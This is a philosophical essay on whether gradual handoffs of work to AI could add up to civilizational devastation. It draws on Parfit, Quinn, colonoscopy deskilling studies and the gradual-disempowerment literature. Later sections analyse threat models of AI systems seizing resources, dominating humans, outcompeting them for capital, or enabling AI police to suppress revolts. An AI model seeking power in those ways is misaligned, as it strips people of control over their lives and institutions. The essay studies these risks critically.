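This line of thought has long had critics. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, criticized Parfit for believing that we can keep such rankings consistent by allowing that people are mistaken about their own pain. But it is hard to see how a pain could get worse over a thousand steps without getting worse at any of them. Hedden's argument is more convincing than Kagan's because it does not depend on what the victim would say.

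Influence over a government is at least as vague as pain. No one could point to the official whose replacement ended citizens' say. But more exact quantities underlie influence, such as the chance that a cruel rule takes effect. If replacing one official raises that chance from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent, claimants have lost something, though none of them will notice. So the vagueness of "having influence" is a poor reason to think that citizens could lose much of their influence without any single replacement reducing it.

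### Steps that are neither better nor worse

Hedden also describes a more serious gap in the accounting argument. Two things may be what philosophers call *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal either. He gives the example of a job in philosophy and a job in journalism. If someone finds neither better, an extra hundred dollars for the philosophy job would probably not settle the matter, though it would if the two had been exactly equal.

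Things can get worse over a series of steps even when each state is on a par with the one before. Hedden imagines a torture machine that alternates between burning and throbbing pain while the intensity slowly rises. If people can't weigh one kind of pain exactly against the other, no step is clearly worse than the one before, but the last state is far worse than the first. He suggests that climate change may be like this, since a small increase in emissions makes some people more comfortable and others less so.

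The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose people rate it on speed and on the quality of its hearings, and it starts with 10 points for each. The ministry first lets AI decide claims, which raises speed to 12 but lowers hearing quality to 7. Later it also lets AI hear appeals. Claimants can now argue their case for as long as they like, which raises hearing quality to 9, but appeals multiply and speed falls to 9.

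| | Speed | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 |
| AI decides claims | 12 | 7 |
| AI also hears appeals | 9 | 9 |

The office ends up worse on both speed and hearings. But if people agree only that a point of hearing is worth somewhere between half a point and two points of speed, they cannot say that either handoff made things worse. Someone who cares most about speed will approve of the first and regret the second, and someone who cares most about hearings will think the reverse. Under any exact weighting, one of the handoffs did harm, as the accounting argument requires, but which one depends on the weighting.

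Something like this seems likely for AI in general, since people don't agree on how to weigh cheaper goods against a weaker say in government. It would also help to explain why people could argue about each handoff for years without agreeing that any was a mistake. Steps that are not clearly worse can add up to a decline, but if each step is clearly better on every reasonable way of weighing the gains and losses, the end result must be better too.

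Hedden also applies his cancelling proof to the machine with two kinds of pain, and concludes that someone with no idea how many others will take part should expect to do harm. After the cancelling, taking part differs from not taking part only by a small chance of the last outcome instead of the first, and everyone agrees that the last is worse. The argument depends on a theory of how to choose between things that are on a par, which Hedden uses without fully defending.

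### Whether handoffs have thresholds

The threshold in the example is stipulated, and Shrader-Frechette's complaint that Parfit relied on unrealistic examples could apply here too. Kulveit and his co-authors do not say after how many handoffs humans lose control, but they do describe several self-reinforcing processes, and such processes can produce thresholds.

When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, which makes AI more necessary and encourages further automation. Culture can have a network effect too. As more entertainment and conversation passes through AI systems, people who avoid them miss more of it. Kulveit and his co-authors imagine that people may eventually be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

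Changes in one system also reinforce changes in another. If the state taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their wages, those people would depend more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. Kulveit and his co-authors call this "shifting the burden" because trying to solve the economic problem makes the political one worse.

Reinforcement doesn't always produce a threshold. Suppose each handoff leads to an average of *r* further handoffs by other makers. If *r* is 0.5, one handoff leads to half a handoff, then a quarter and so on, for a total of 2 including the first. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10. Reinforcement increases the total in both cases, but the process ends. If *r* reaches 1, the process continues until there is hardly anything left to hand off. A society in which *r* slowly rises would therefore have a threshold at 1, but people might not notice when they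 crossed it, because the harm would come from the handoffs that followed.

These chain reactions also make it harder to say what one handoff does. A marginal effect, as defined here, holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it leaves out any handoffs that the first one encourages. Kagan sets aside a similar effect in his chicken example, where one person's purchase may encourage others to buy, although he thinks such effects are often significant and may be decisive. A maker that counted the handoffs it encouraged might find that a useful handoff was harmful overall. But a firm's rivals will probably adopt AI whatever that firm does if a hundred other companies are already putting pressure on them.

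The use of force is probably the clearest candidate for a sharp threshold. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that governments have always needed soldiers and police who could refuse an order. Suppose a government has 1,000 guards and needs 600 to break up a protest. It replaces them with machines one at a time, perhaps because the machines make fewer mistakes and injure fewer people. As long as it has fewer than 600 machines, the human guards can stop it by refusing together. The 600th replacement removes that power, and the remaining 400 make no further difference. In reality some guards would obey, the size of the protest would vary, and nobody could know the threshold in advance, but on any given day some number of machines would be enough to break up the protest even if human guards refused.

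The effects on wages look more gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified graph, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Past the peak, further automation lowers wages, so many steps do harm when they happen. This resembles the earlier example of rising costs more than the sudden loss at the 60th handoff. A government that tracked wages would have some chance of noticing the decline.

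Bostrom used global warming to illustrate slightly damaging actions, even though he also described a variant with a quiet first phase and then a sudden rise, which is close to a threshold. He may have meant that each emission contributes to the sudden rise or risks triggering it, but he can hardly have required each tonne to do noticeable damage on its own.

A society may also have many small thresholds instead of one large one. A town may lose its last employer that needs local workers, or a ministry its last official who understands the old rules. Suppose the 100 handoffs cause a loss of 100 at every tenth one, instead of 1,000 at the 60th. The total change is still −900. If the handoffs stop at 97, no single maker could have prevented any of the nine losses, so overdetermination is still possible. But no maker can now be far from a threshold. Unless it can predict the final number to within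 ten, it has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 100, and its expected effect is again −9. Budolfson's T-shirt buyer could feel safe because Richard's sales never came within 2,000 of the number that mattered. A firm or ministry facing many small thresholds would have no such margin, even if it were certain that nearly everyone else would adopt AI.

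## Costs that come later and choices that cannot be undone

The accounting argument assumes that the figures for each handoff include every effect, however late, and that the same standard of value applies throughout. Decisions often meet neither condition. Firms tend to look only a year or two ahead, and people judge a change by what they want at the time. So a handoff can look beneficial because some of its harm hasn't happened yet, or because people no longer mind what they lost.

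Some of these costs fall on whoever makes the choice. A firm that forgets how to do its own purchasing, for example, may harm mainly itself. Bostrom's category doesn't obviously cover this case, because his drivers harm other people.

### Skills lost through disuse

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors who regularly used such software performed when it was off.

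The researchers used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from about three months before the change with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 at each centre so that doctors could get used to the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

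The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. AI exposure remained associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that trends over time, seasonal variation and other changes in the mix of patients could still be responsible. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

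A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment, their before-and-after difference was also not statistically significant.

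The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore fade once the software is gone. But three of the less experienced doctors in their study did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Learners might also have improved over those months anyway, which could hide a loss.

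Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gains 8.1 points with AI and loses 6 without it, its overall detection rate rises if it uses AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. However, those trials compared assisted with unassisted examinations. If the unassisted doctors had already lost 6 points, AI put them only 2.1 points above their original level, and the clinic would need to use AI in more than about 74 per cent of examinations to improve its overall rate. A clinic that looked only at its assisted results would see an improvement in either case.

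Losing a skill matters less when nobody will need it again. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It doesn't count this as disempowering, because people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. But doctors still need to be able to spot adenomas themselves as long as the software is sometimes switched off or wrong.

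### Ability that nobody builds

People can also fail to acquire a skill because they expect AI to replace it. Suppose the pump manufacturer can train a junior buyer for 20,000 dollars, and the training makes the buyer worth an extra 5,000 dollars a year. Over ten years, the training brings in 50,000 dollars, more than it costs. If the firm expects AI to take over in three years, it expects only 15,000 dollars from the training, so it reasonably cancels it. If AI actually takes ten years, the firm has missed a net gain of 30,000 dollars per buyer.

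The lack of training also makes later handoffs look better. Suppose a trained buyer does work worth 100, an untrained one 80 and the AI system 90, all at the same cost. A firm with trained buyers would lose 10 by handing over the work, while a firm that had stopped training would gain 10. The second firm's managers would be right to call the handoff an improvement, but the work would still be worth 10 less than when the firm had trained buyers.

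The whole loss came before the handoff, when the firm stopped training people. Anyone who checked only whether each handoff did good would find nothing wrong. The accounting argument still holds if the decision to stop training is counted, but that decision would be easy to leave out because it handed no work to a machine and nobody lost a job.

Losses of this kind are also hard to measure. A researcher can test a doctor before and after the arrival of AI, but somebody who never learned the work has no earlier result to compare against. Hao and colleagues reported that teams that use AI have fewer junior scientists. This could be an early sign of the same loss, though the teams may have had other reasons for hiring fewer of them.

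### The value of a way back

All else equal, a handoff is worth more if the ministry can reverse it. Suppose the ministry thinks its benefits system has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and bringing in 10 million dollars a year, and a 20 per cent chance of failing and costing 30 million a year. It will learn which after one year. An irreversible handoff has an expected value of 2 million a year, or 20 million over ten years. If the ministry can go back to human officials after the first year if the system has failed, it expects 2 million in that year and 8 million in each of the other nine, or 74 million in all.

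The ability to go back therefore has what economists would call an *option value* of 54 million dollars. This would justify paying quite a lot to keep some officials in practice. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the ministry will never need them, in which case they will look like a waste in every year's budget. If the ministry dismisses them, its accounts will show the saving at once but not the loss of the option.

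Chin and colleagues include this kind of loss in their account of control, which requires being able to change goals as well as set them. A minister who can choose the rules for disability benefit when the system is installed, but can't get anyone to change them later, has lost some control even if the system follows the original rules perfectly.

People's choices can also destroy an option that belonged to others. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a "tyranny of small decisions", in which many small choices produce a large result that nobody chose. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers usually preferred to drive or fly, but the train was the only reliable way in and out in bad weather. Each trip by car made sense assuming the train would still be there, but enough of these trips ended the service.

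Suppose, to use invented figures, that the railway loses 300,000 dollars a year, and that 20,000 residents would each pay 20 dollars a year to know that they could take the train in a snowstorm. Together they would pay 400,000 dollars, more than the loss, so the railway is worth keeping. But it can sell tickets only to people who travel, so it closes. If the residents had voted once on whether to keep it, they might well have saved it.

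Human buyers could disappear in a similar way. A pump manufacturer that dismisses its ten buyers may assume that it could hire others if the AI system failed. This is reasonable while thousands of firms still employ buyers. But if all of them dismiss their buyers on the same assumption, young people stop entering the trade and soon there is nobody to hire. Each dismissal then makes it slightly harder for every other firm to return to human buyers, which is an ordinary external cost.

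In an endnote, Bostrom looks for black balls among other species by treating evolutionary changes as inventions. A species may adapt to a narrow niche and irreversibly lose traits it would need in a wider range of environments. He also mentions spiders that develop inbred social systems and flowering plants that switch to fertilizing themselves. Each change can be an advantage when it spreads and still lead the population to extinction.

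These cases are close to examples of beneficial steps leading to disaster, but the benefit is rather narrow. Natural selection favours a plant that leaves more descendants than its neighbours, whether or not the population gains. The first plant to fertilize itself does not suffer for it, but its distant descendants do when they face a new disease or a drier climate with too little variety among them. So the endnote supports the idea that steps that benefit whoever takes them can end in ruin, but it is much weaker evidence about steps that benefit everyone. Natural selection also has no foresight, whereas a firm could at least consider what it is giving up.

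### Preferences that adapt

Aesop's fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what is available *adaptive preferences*. They create a different problem from an overlooked harm, because an assessment may include every harm even though the standard used to judge those harms has changed.

Suppose applicants for disability benefit value a conversation with an official at 300 dollars and a quick answer at 200. An AI system that gives them the answer without the conversation leaves them 100 dollars worse off by their own standard. Twenty years later, most applicants have never dealt with an official and value the conversation at only 50 dollars. They think the system is worth 150 dollars more than the old arrangement, and they would vote against going back.

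Both groups are sincere, and it's not clear that the earlier one is right. People often come to like a change because they find their fears were exaggerated. If an applicant had tried both arrangements and preferred the AI, that preference would be good evidence in its favor. The later applicants have tried only one, so their approval is weaker evidence. They might have felt differently if the ministry had kept a few offices open for comparison.

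The accounting argument fails if the standard of value changes over time, unless somebody picks one standard and sticks to it. If applicants in 2030 and applicants in 2050 judge different handoffs, each by what they value at the time, adding their verdicts is like adding dollars to yen. People could judge every handoff good when it happened, even though the first generation would have regarded the final result as a disaster.

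As people adapt to a new arrangement, they also place less value on being able to return to the old one. The ministry's 54-million-dollar option is worth nothing to people who can no longer imagine wanting to use it. They may be right if the old arrangement was worse, but they would feel the same way if it had been better.

### Quinn's self-torturer

One person can bring about a regrettable result without rivals or a change of taste. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined someone who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive 10,000 dollars, but he may never turn it down.

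He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to gain money without more pain. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has 10 million dollars and is in so much pain that he would give all of it back to have the device switched off. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences are circular.

Parfit's victim suffers because a thousand other people turn the dials, whereas the self-torturer turns his own dial and is paid for it. Quinn thought the self-torturer's predicament was common. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his comparisons with eating one more bite, smoking one more puff and enjoying one more idle moment, each of which is pleasant and makes no noticeable difference to a person's looks, lungs or life.

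One objection is that nobody could reasonably have such preferences. If the pain at 1,000 is bad enough to outweigh 10 million dollars, the average step must do more than 10,000 dollars' worth of harm, so at least one step did more harm than the payment was worth. This is the accounting argument applied to one person. It relies on Hedden's point that pain can't get worse over a series of steps without getting worse at any of them. On this view, the self-torturer makes the ordinary mistake of counting a harm as zero because he can't feel it.

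White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, rejects this response. He accepts that someone offered a single choice between two neighbouring settings could reasonably take the higher one and the money. Defenders of standard rational choice theory have to deny this, which White thinks denies the puzzle rather than solving it. He also thinks that steps too small to feel could add up to so much pain, since the device runs for the rest of the man's life and even moderate pain that never stops might ruin his life.

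Most philosophers who accept the puzzle recommend that the self-torturer decide at the start to stop at, say, 300 and then keep to that plan. White objects that this does not explain what goes wrong for a man who never makes a plan, takes the money every week and ends up in agony. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman suggest that his mistake lies in the whole pattern of his choices. A comfortable life is a vague goal, and someone can fail to reach it without any single choice being wrong, much as an author can fail to finish a book although no particular afternoon of writing was essential.

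White also finds this incomplete. He proposes judging each choice by the plans that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not the person adopted one. His proposal fits the pump manufacturer's case fairly well. If a sensible plan would have kept two practised buyers, the firm makes a mistake when it dismisses the second-last one, even if it never made a plan and that dismissal saves money like all the others.

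Quinn lets the man try out any settings he likes at the start of each week, before the dial returns to its previous position. So he can compare his present pain with no pain at all, and at some point he will discover that he has gone too far. If he could then give back the money and return to 0, he would have lost little. The discovery comes too late only because the rules forbid him to turn the dial down.

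### Who has to suffer the damage

Bostrom's definition allows the damage to come late. It is less clear whether the damage may fall on the person who acts, because Bostrom refers to "some slightly damaging action" without saying whom it damages.

Suppose a popular drug makes people feel wonderful but shortens the user's life by an hour a dose. Nearly everyone takes it daily, and so many people die early that civilization collapses. Read literally, the definition covers this case, at least if the users suffer all the direct harm, because a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastation. The incentive may rest on a mistake, but Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition refers to *perceived* self-interest, so he seems to allow for that.

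Bostrom's definition covers purely self-inflicted damage, but his reasons for creating the category suggest that he had damage to others in mind. He writes about externalities and the difficulty of coordination, and says that one careful actor could do practically nothing about a Type-2b vulnerability. By contrast, a person who stopped taking the drug would help herself a great deal, whatever everyone else did. Good information might be enough to solve that problem, without policing or world government.

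A loss that falls only on the firm that delegated, such as the manufacturer's loss of its buyers' unrecorded knowledge, is a net harm but not a harm to others. How much a later cost counts depends on how heavily the firm discounts the future, so two firms that expect the same events could disagree about whether a handoff was damaging. Suppose the pump manufacturer saves 700,000 dollars a year for ten years, then loses 10 million in the eleventh because its system fails and nobody remembers how to order parts. Without discounting, it loses 3 million overall. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year it still loses about 440,000 dollars in today's money, but at 8 per cent it gains about 410,000.

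However, few of these losses fall only on those who delegate. The Polish clinics adopted the AI, but if their doctors became less skilled, patients went home with undetected adenomas. A firm that stops training buyers leaves other firms with fewer people to hire. A director who saves money this year may have retired by the time the system fails, leaving a successor and new shareholders to bear the loss. Most of the delayed losses from handoffs therefore include some harm to others, and to that extent they fit Bostrom's category whether or not self-inflicted damage counts.

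### Mistakes that people notice

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary mistakes, and that having to correct them doesn't make a civilization vulnerable. Firms and clinics often adopt a new tool too eagerly, discover the harm and adjust. In endoscopy, for example, researchers were looking for lost skill within months of the software's arrival. A clinic that worries about this loss can have its doctors practise without AI, and the Norwegian results suggest that this might be enough.

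Whether people notice depends on the signals they get, and *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence about these. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's or lead them to act against their values. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another is Duvenaud.) The researchers call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what a person believed or did afterwards.

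Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, that would be 76,000 a day. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. The second group included people who sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it.

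The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted the AI's value judgements, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

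This partly supports the sceptic, since people who saw that they had made a mistake said so. But the low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to find these cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more troubling, since people can't correct an error that they experience as a discovery. The usual training methods wouldn't necessarily correct it either. On 360 artificial test prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones.

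The study is limited to one company's chatbot and to single conversations, so it can't follow a person over months. Users who give ratings may differ from those who don't, and those who did rated whole conversations without seeing what a better answer would have looked like. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Finally, a ministry that has closed its regional offices usually can't stop relying on AI as quickly as a person who asks a chatbot what to text a boyfriend.

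Noticing a mistake helps only if one can still undo it. Suppose a firm replaces its buyers with an AI purchasing system that has a 5 per cent chance of serious failure each year. The firm has a 77 per cent chance of getting through the first five years without a failure, and during that time the dismissals will look wise. If the system fails in year three, the firm can probably rehire some of its buyers, but by year 20 most of them will have retired, and if other firms also dismissed theirs, there may be no one left to train replacements.

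The sceptic is probably right about most handoffs in their first years, when former staff are still around and the old files still make sense. The argument is weaker for skills that take decades to build and failures that seldom occur. Irreversibility also makes it more plausible that losses people inflict only on themselves could endanger civilization. People continue doing things that harm others because they don't bear the harm themselves, but they may also continue doing things that harm only themselves if they discover the harm too late for stopping to help.

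## Whether losing human influence counts as devastation

If people lost their influence over the economy and the state but still lived well, it is not obvious that this would be terrible. That makes it hard to call a handoff slightly damaging merely because it contributed to the loss. So whether handoffs fit Bostrom's category depends partly on how bad the end result is, and people who expect much the same future disagree about that.

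### Bostrom's minimum

Bostrom counts as civilizational devastation any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population today is more than 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression probably cut world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss lasted only a few years.

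He set the minimum there because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic remedies. He writes that someone who values living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. This suggests he thinks people can reasonably give up some self-government to avoid devastation. But humans would presumably still run a world government, so they would lose much less influence than Kulveit and his co-authors fear they will lose to AI.

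The phrase "at least as bad as" does not require deaths or lost output, so a loss of human influence could count as devastation if it were bad enough. The word "event" fits less well, because people would lose their influence over decades. But Bostrom's example of global warming is also slow, so he almost certainly did not mean to exclude slow disasters.

GDP is a poor guide here in any case. Suppose world output rises tenfold, from 100 trillion dollars a year to 1,000 trillion, but people's share of it falls from 100 per cent to 4 per cent. They would have 40 trillion to live on, 60 per cent less than before. With a share of 20 per cent, they would have twice as much as before, but GDP would be the same.

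### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may keep or increase their wealth while their share of economic power shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a share of GDP, and people live on investments, government payments or a basic income. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building vast computing centres for purposes that mean nothing to humans.

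Relative disempowerment could look good in politics too. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. People would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and even tell them what the law is. For culture, Kulveit and his co-authors compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, although their cultures are marginal within modern states. They call the cultural version "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would be less able to resist harmful ideas and habits.

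*Absolute disempowerment* means people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is still rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making things that only humans need. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment remained nearly free. A state that no longer needed its citizens might also become openly hostile to them.

Absolute disempowerment could easily reach Bostrom's minimum for devastation, because people who could not get food would die. Relative disempowerment does not obviously reach it, since nobody need die early, output rises, and many people might prefer that world to this one. Kulveit and his co-authors still call it an enormous loss of human potential, even if the quality of life never falls below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chose.

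Bostrom briefly considers something similar in an endnote. He imagines rulers willing to kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources, once an AI police force can suppress revolts and robots can replace workers. But he thinks the same technology would often weaken their reasons for doing so. The police could keep them in power without mass killing, and an automated economy could give every citizen a high standard of living for a smaller fraction of national income. That is a reason to expect citizens to live comfortably without power rather than be massacred, although it assumes the rulers would be willing to spend the money.

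### A permanent loss of potential

Bostrom also mentions an existential-risk version of his hypothesis, in which at some level of technology, by default, either Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct or something permanently blights "our future potential for realizing value". He doesn't adopt this version, because he thinks a lesser disaster would justify drastic remedies.

Relative disempowerment is more likely to count as devastation under the existential version. If humans could have built a far better future and have permanently lost the ability to do so, that loss may qualify even if they live comfortably now. Kulveit and his co-authors make roughly this claim when they call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe. They add that it could plausibly end in extinction because human flourishing takes a lot of resources.

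But the existential version requires the loss to be permanent. If people went hungry for 20 years and then regained control, that would be devastation by the ordinary standard but not an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe without devastation is harder to imagine, since almost anyone who thinks humanity's whole future has been ruined will also think this at least as bad as 15 per cent of people dying. The main effect of using the existential version is therefore that one has to argue that the future would have been much better under human direction, rather than predict deaths or lost output.

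Another question is whose potential counts. AI systems built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, if they are intelligent and alive in the relevant sense. If their civilization flourished, one could say that the potential had been realized, though not by humans.

### The aristocrats who did not suffer

Matthew Barnett made an objection of this kind in January 2025, when Kulveit posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. He asked whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence during industrialization, but few people now regret it. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained.

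Barnett thinks the same could happen with AI. Humans could trade with AI systems that have different goals, and both could benefit. The AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Most people think it is good for children to grow up and pursue their own aims, provided they do so peacefully and lawfully, and Barnett would extend this view to AI.

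Barnett had made a related complaint in April 2024, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He wrote that the word "disempowerment" covers both a world in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of income but live very well, and far worse outcomes. He considered the first acceptable and more or less the default, and the second less likely. Showing only that one or the other will happen does not show that anything bad will. This seems right, and it applies to anyone who infers that "civilization is devastated" from "humans lose influence" without saying which kind of loss they mean.

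*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) draws a warning from the same history. The aristocrats' capital was farmland, but the growth was in factories and railways, and much of the new wealth went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits. Investors also have much less control over a company than the people who run it. If AI systems run the firms, human owners may therefore lose control long before they lose legal ownership.

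The essay nevertheless agrees with Barnett about living standards. It expects people to live considerably better during a transition that may last decades or centuries, and to keep political power on Earth after they lose economic power. It argues that humanity's long-term survival depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much they need the same resources as people.

### What humans would have to trade

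Ian Turner, another commenter, asked Barnett what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that humans would own land, businesses and investments. Retired people already live comfortably on savings, investments and government support.

Turner replied that AI systems would probably manage capital better than humans and might end up owning all of it. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of the world's wealth and AI systems with 10 per cent. Humans earn 4 per cent a year, AI systems earn 8 per cent, and both reinvest everything. After a century, humans are about 50 times richer but own only 17 per cent of the total. So far this supports Barnett, since few people would call a fiftyfold gain a disaster.

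Land is different because nobody can produce much more of it. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, humans who could once have bought 90 per cent of it can now buy 17 per cent, even though they can buy far more of everything that machines can multiply. A falling share of wealth can therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, without theft or violence, if people need the scarce good to live. Food might need little land by then, so this is a possibility rather than a forecast, but it shows that rising average wealth isn't enough to make people safe.

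Humans also have to keep their property. Barnett pointed out that any individual is already helpless against the rest of society, yet most people don't live in fear, because the law protects them. He thinks laws could protect humans from more powerful AI systems in the same way. Turner doubted that such laws could bind superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

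The chimpanzee comparison is a bit unfair, since humans already have laws and could build AI systems to respect them. Barnett's comparison with individuals also has a weakness. The law protects retired people partly because voters expect to grow old and have parents they care about, and partly because a state that robbed its citizens would lose their cooperation. AI may remove that last reason, which is the main worry in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

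States that live on oil money offer some evidence of what happens when governments depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors describe how these "rentier states" can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. People who don't pay taxes also take less part in politics. Even these states need human soldiers and officials, so a government that ran on AI might have more freedom to ignore its population. The aristocrats had an easier time in this respect, because they lost power to a society that still needed people, and their grandchildren could get jobs in it.

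### A kind owner's pets

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a future in which the laws hold and AI systems treat people generously forever would still be disastrous. He follows Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. A superintelligent AI would have this power however friendly it was. Sparrow compares people in this position to pets, which are still pets even when their owners are kind.

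One could object that society as a whole has the same capacity to interfere in an individual's life. A follower of Pettit can reply that courts and elections force those in power to take people's interests into account, so their power is not arbitrary. Barnett and Turner disagreed about whether that would remain true under AI. If people could enforce their rights against AI systems, Sparrow's complaint would be much weaker.

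It is also unclear whether being well-kept pets is as bad as Bostrom's minimum. A crude test is whether you would accept a 15 per cent chance of dying to avoid a comfortable life without any say in how the world is run. Probably few people would accept that risk for one lifetime. More might accept it to spare every later generation as well, but then much of the badness comes from the loss being permanent, which is the subject of the existential version of the hypothesis.

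### How strong AI would have to be

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss that AI systems could cause. They *dominate* humans if they exercise illegitimate power over them, *incapacitate* humans if they take away people's ability to build flourishing lives, and *disenfranchise* humans if humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, while absolute disempowerment also involves incapacitation. Bales imagines AI systems running a civilization across the galaxy while humans keep most of the Earth's resources. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened, but might be doing very well on Earth.

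AI systems could gain a great deal of power without humans losing any. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. So Bales asks what would have to be true for AI systems' gains to reduce humanity's power, assuming that the systems seek power and don't care about human flourishing.

AI systems might want to control people in order to use their labour or stop them from interfering. They would have to be strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to still benefit from human work or have something to fear from human anger. Bales calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure that it exists. Even within it, trade might take fewer resources and be safer than force, as is often the case between countries.

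Alternatively, AI systems might take the resources that people need, and humans could then lose everything even if they were no use or threat to the systems. But a system with a modest goal needs only modest resources. Bales argues that a system would probably need both the power to seize nearly everything and goals so large and long-lasting that no amount of resources would satisfy them before it left people without enough to live on. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting such AI speculative.

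This is a good reason for doubt about a sudden takeover, which is Bales's subject. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and his co-authors, whose argument doesn't require any single AI system to be insatiable or all-powerful. Bales allows in his notes that many systems with modest goals might together deprive humans of what they need, as a plague of locusts strips an area of vegetation. He sets that possibility aside because modelling it would take a separate paper. Firms that always want more profit, and states that always want more security, could also supply the insatiability that the AI systems lacked.

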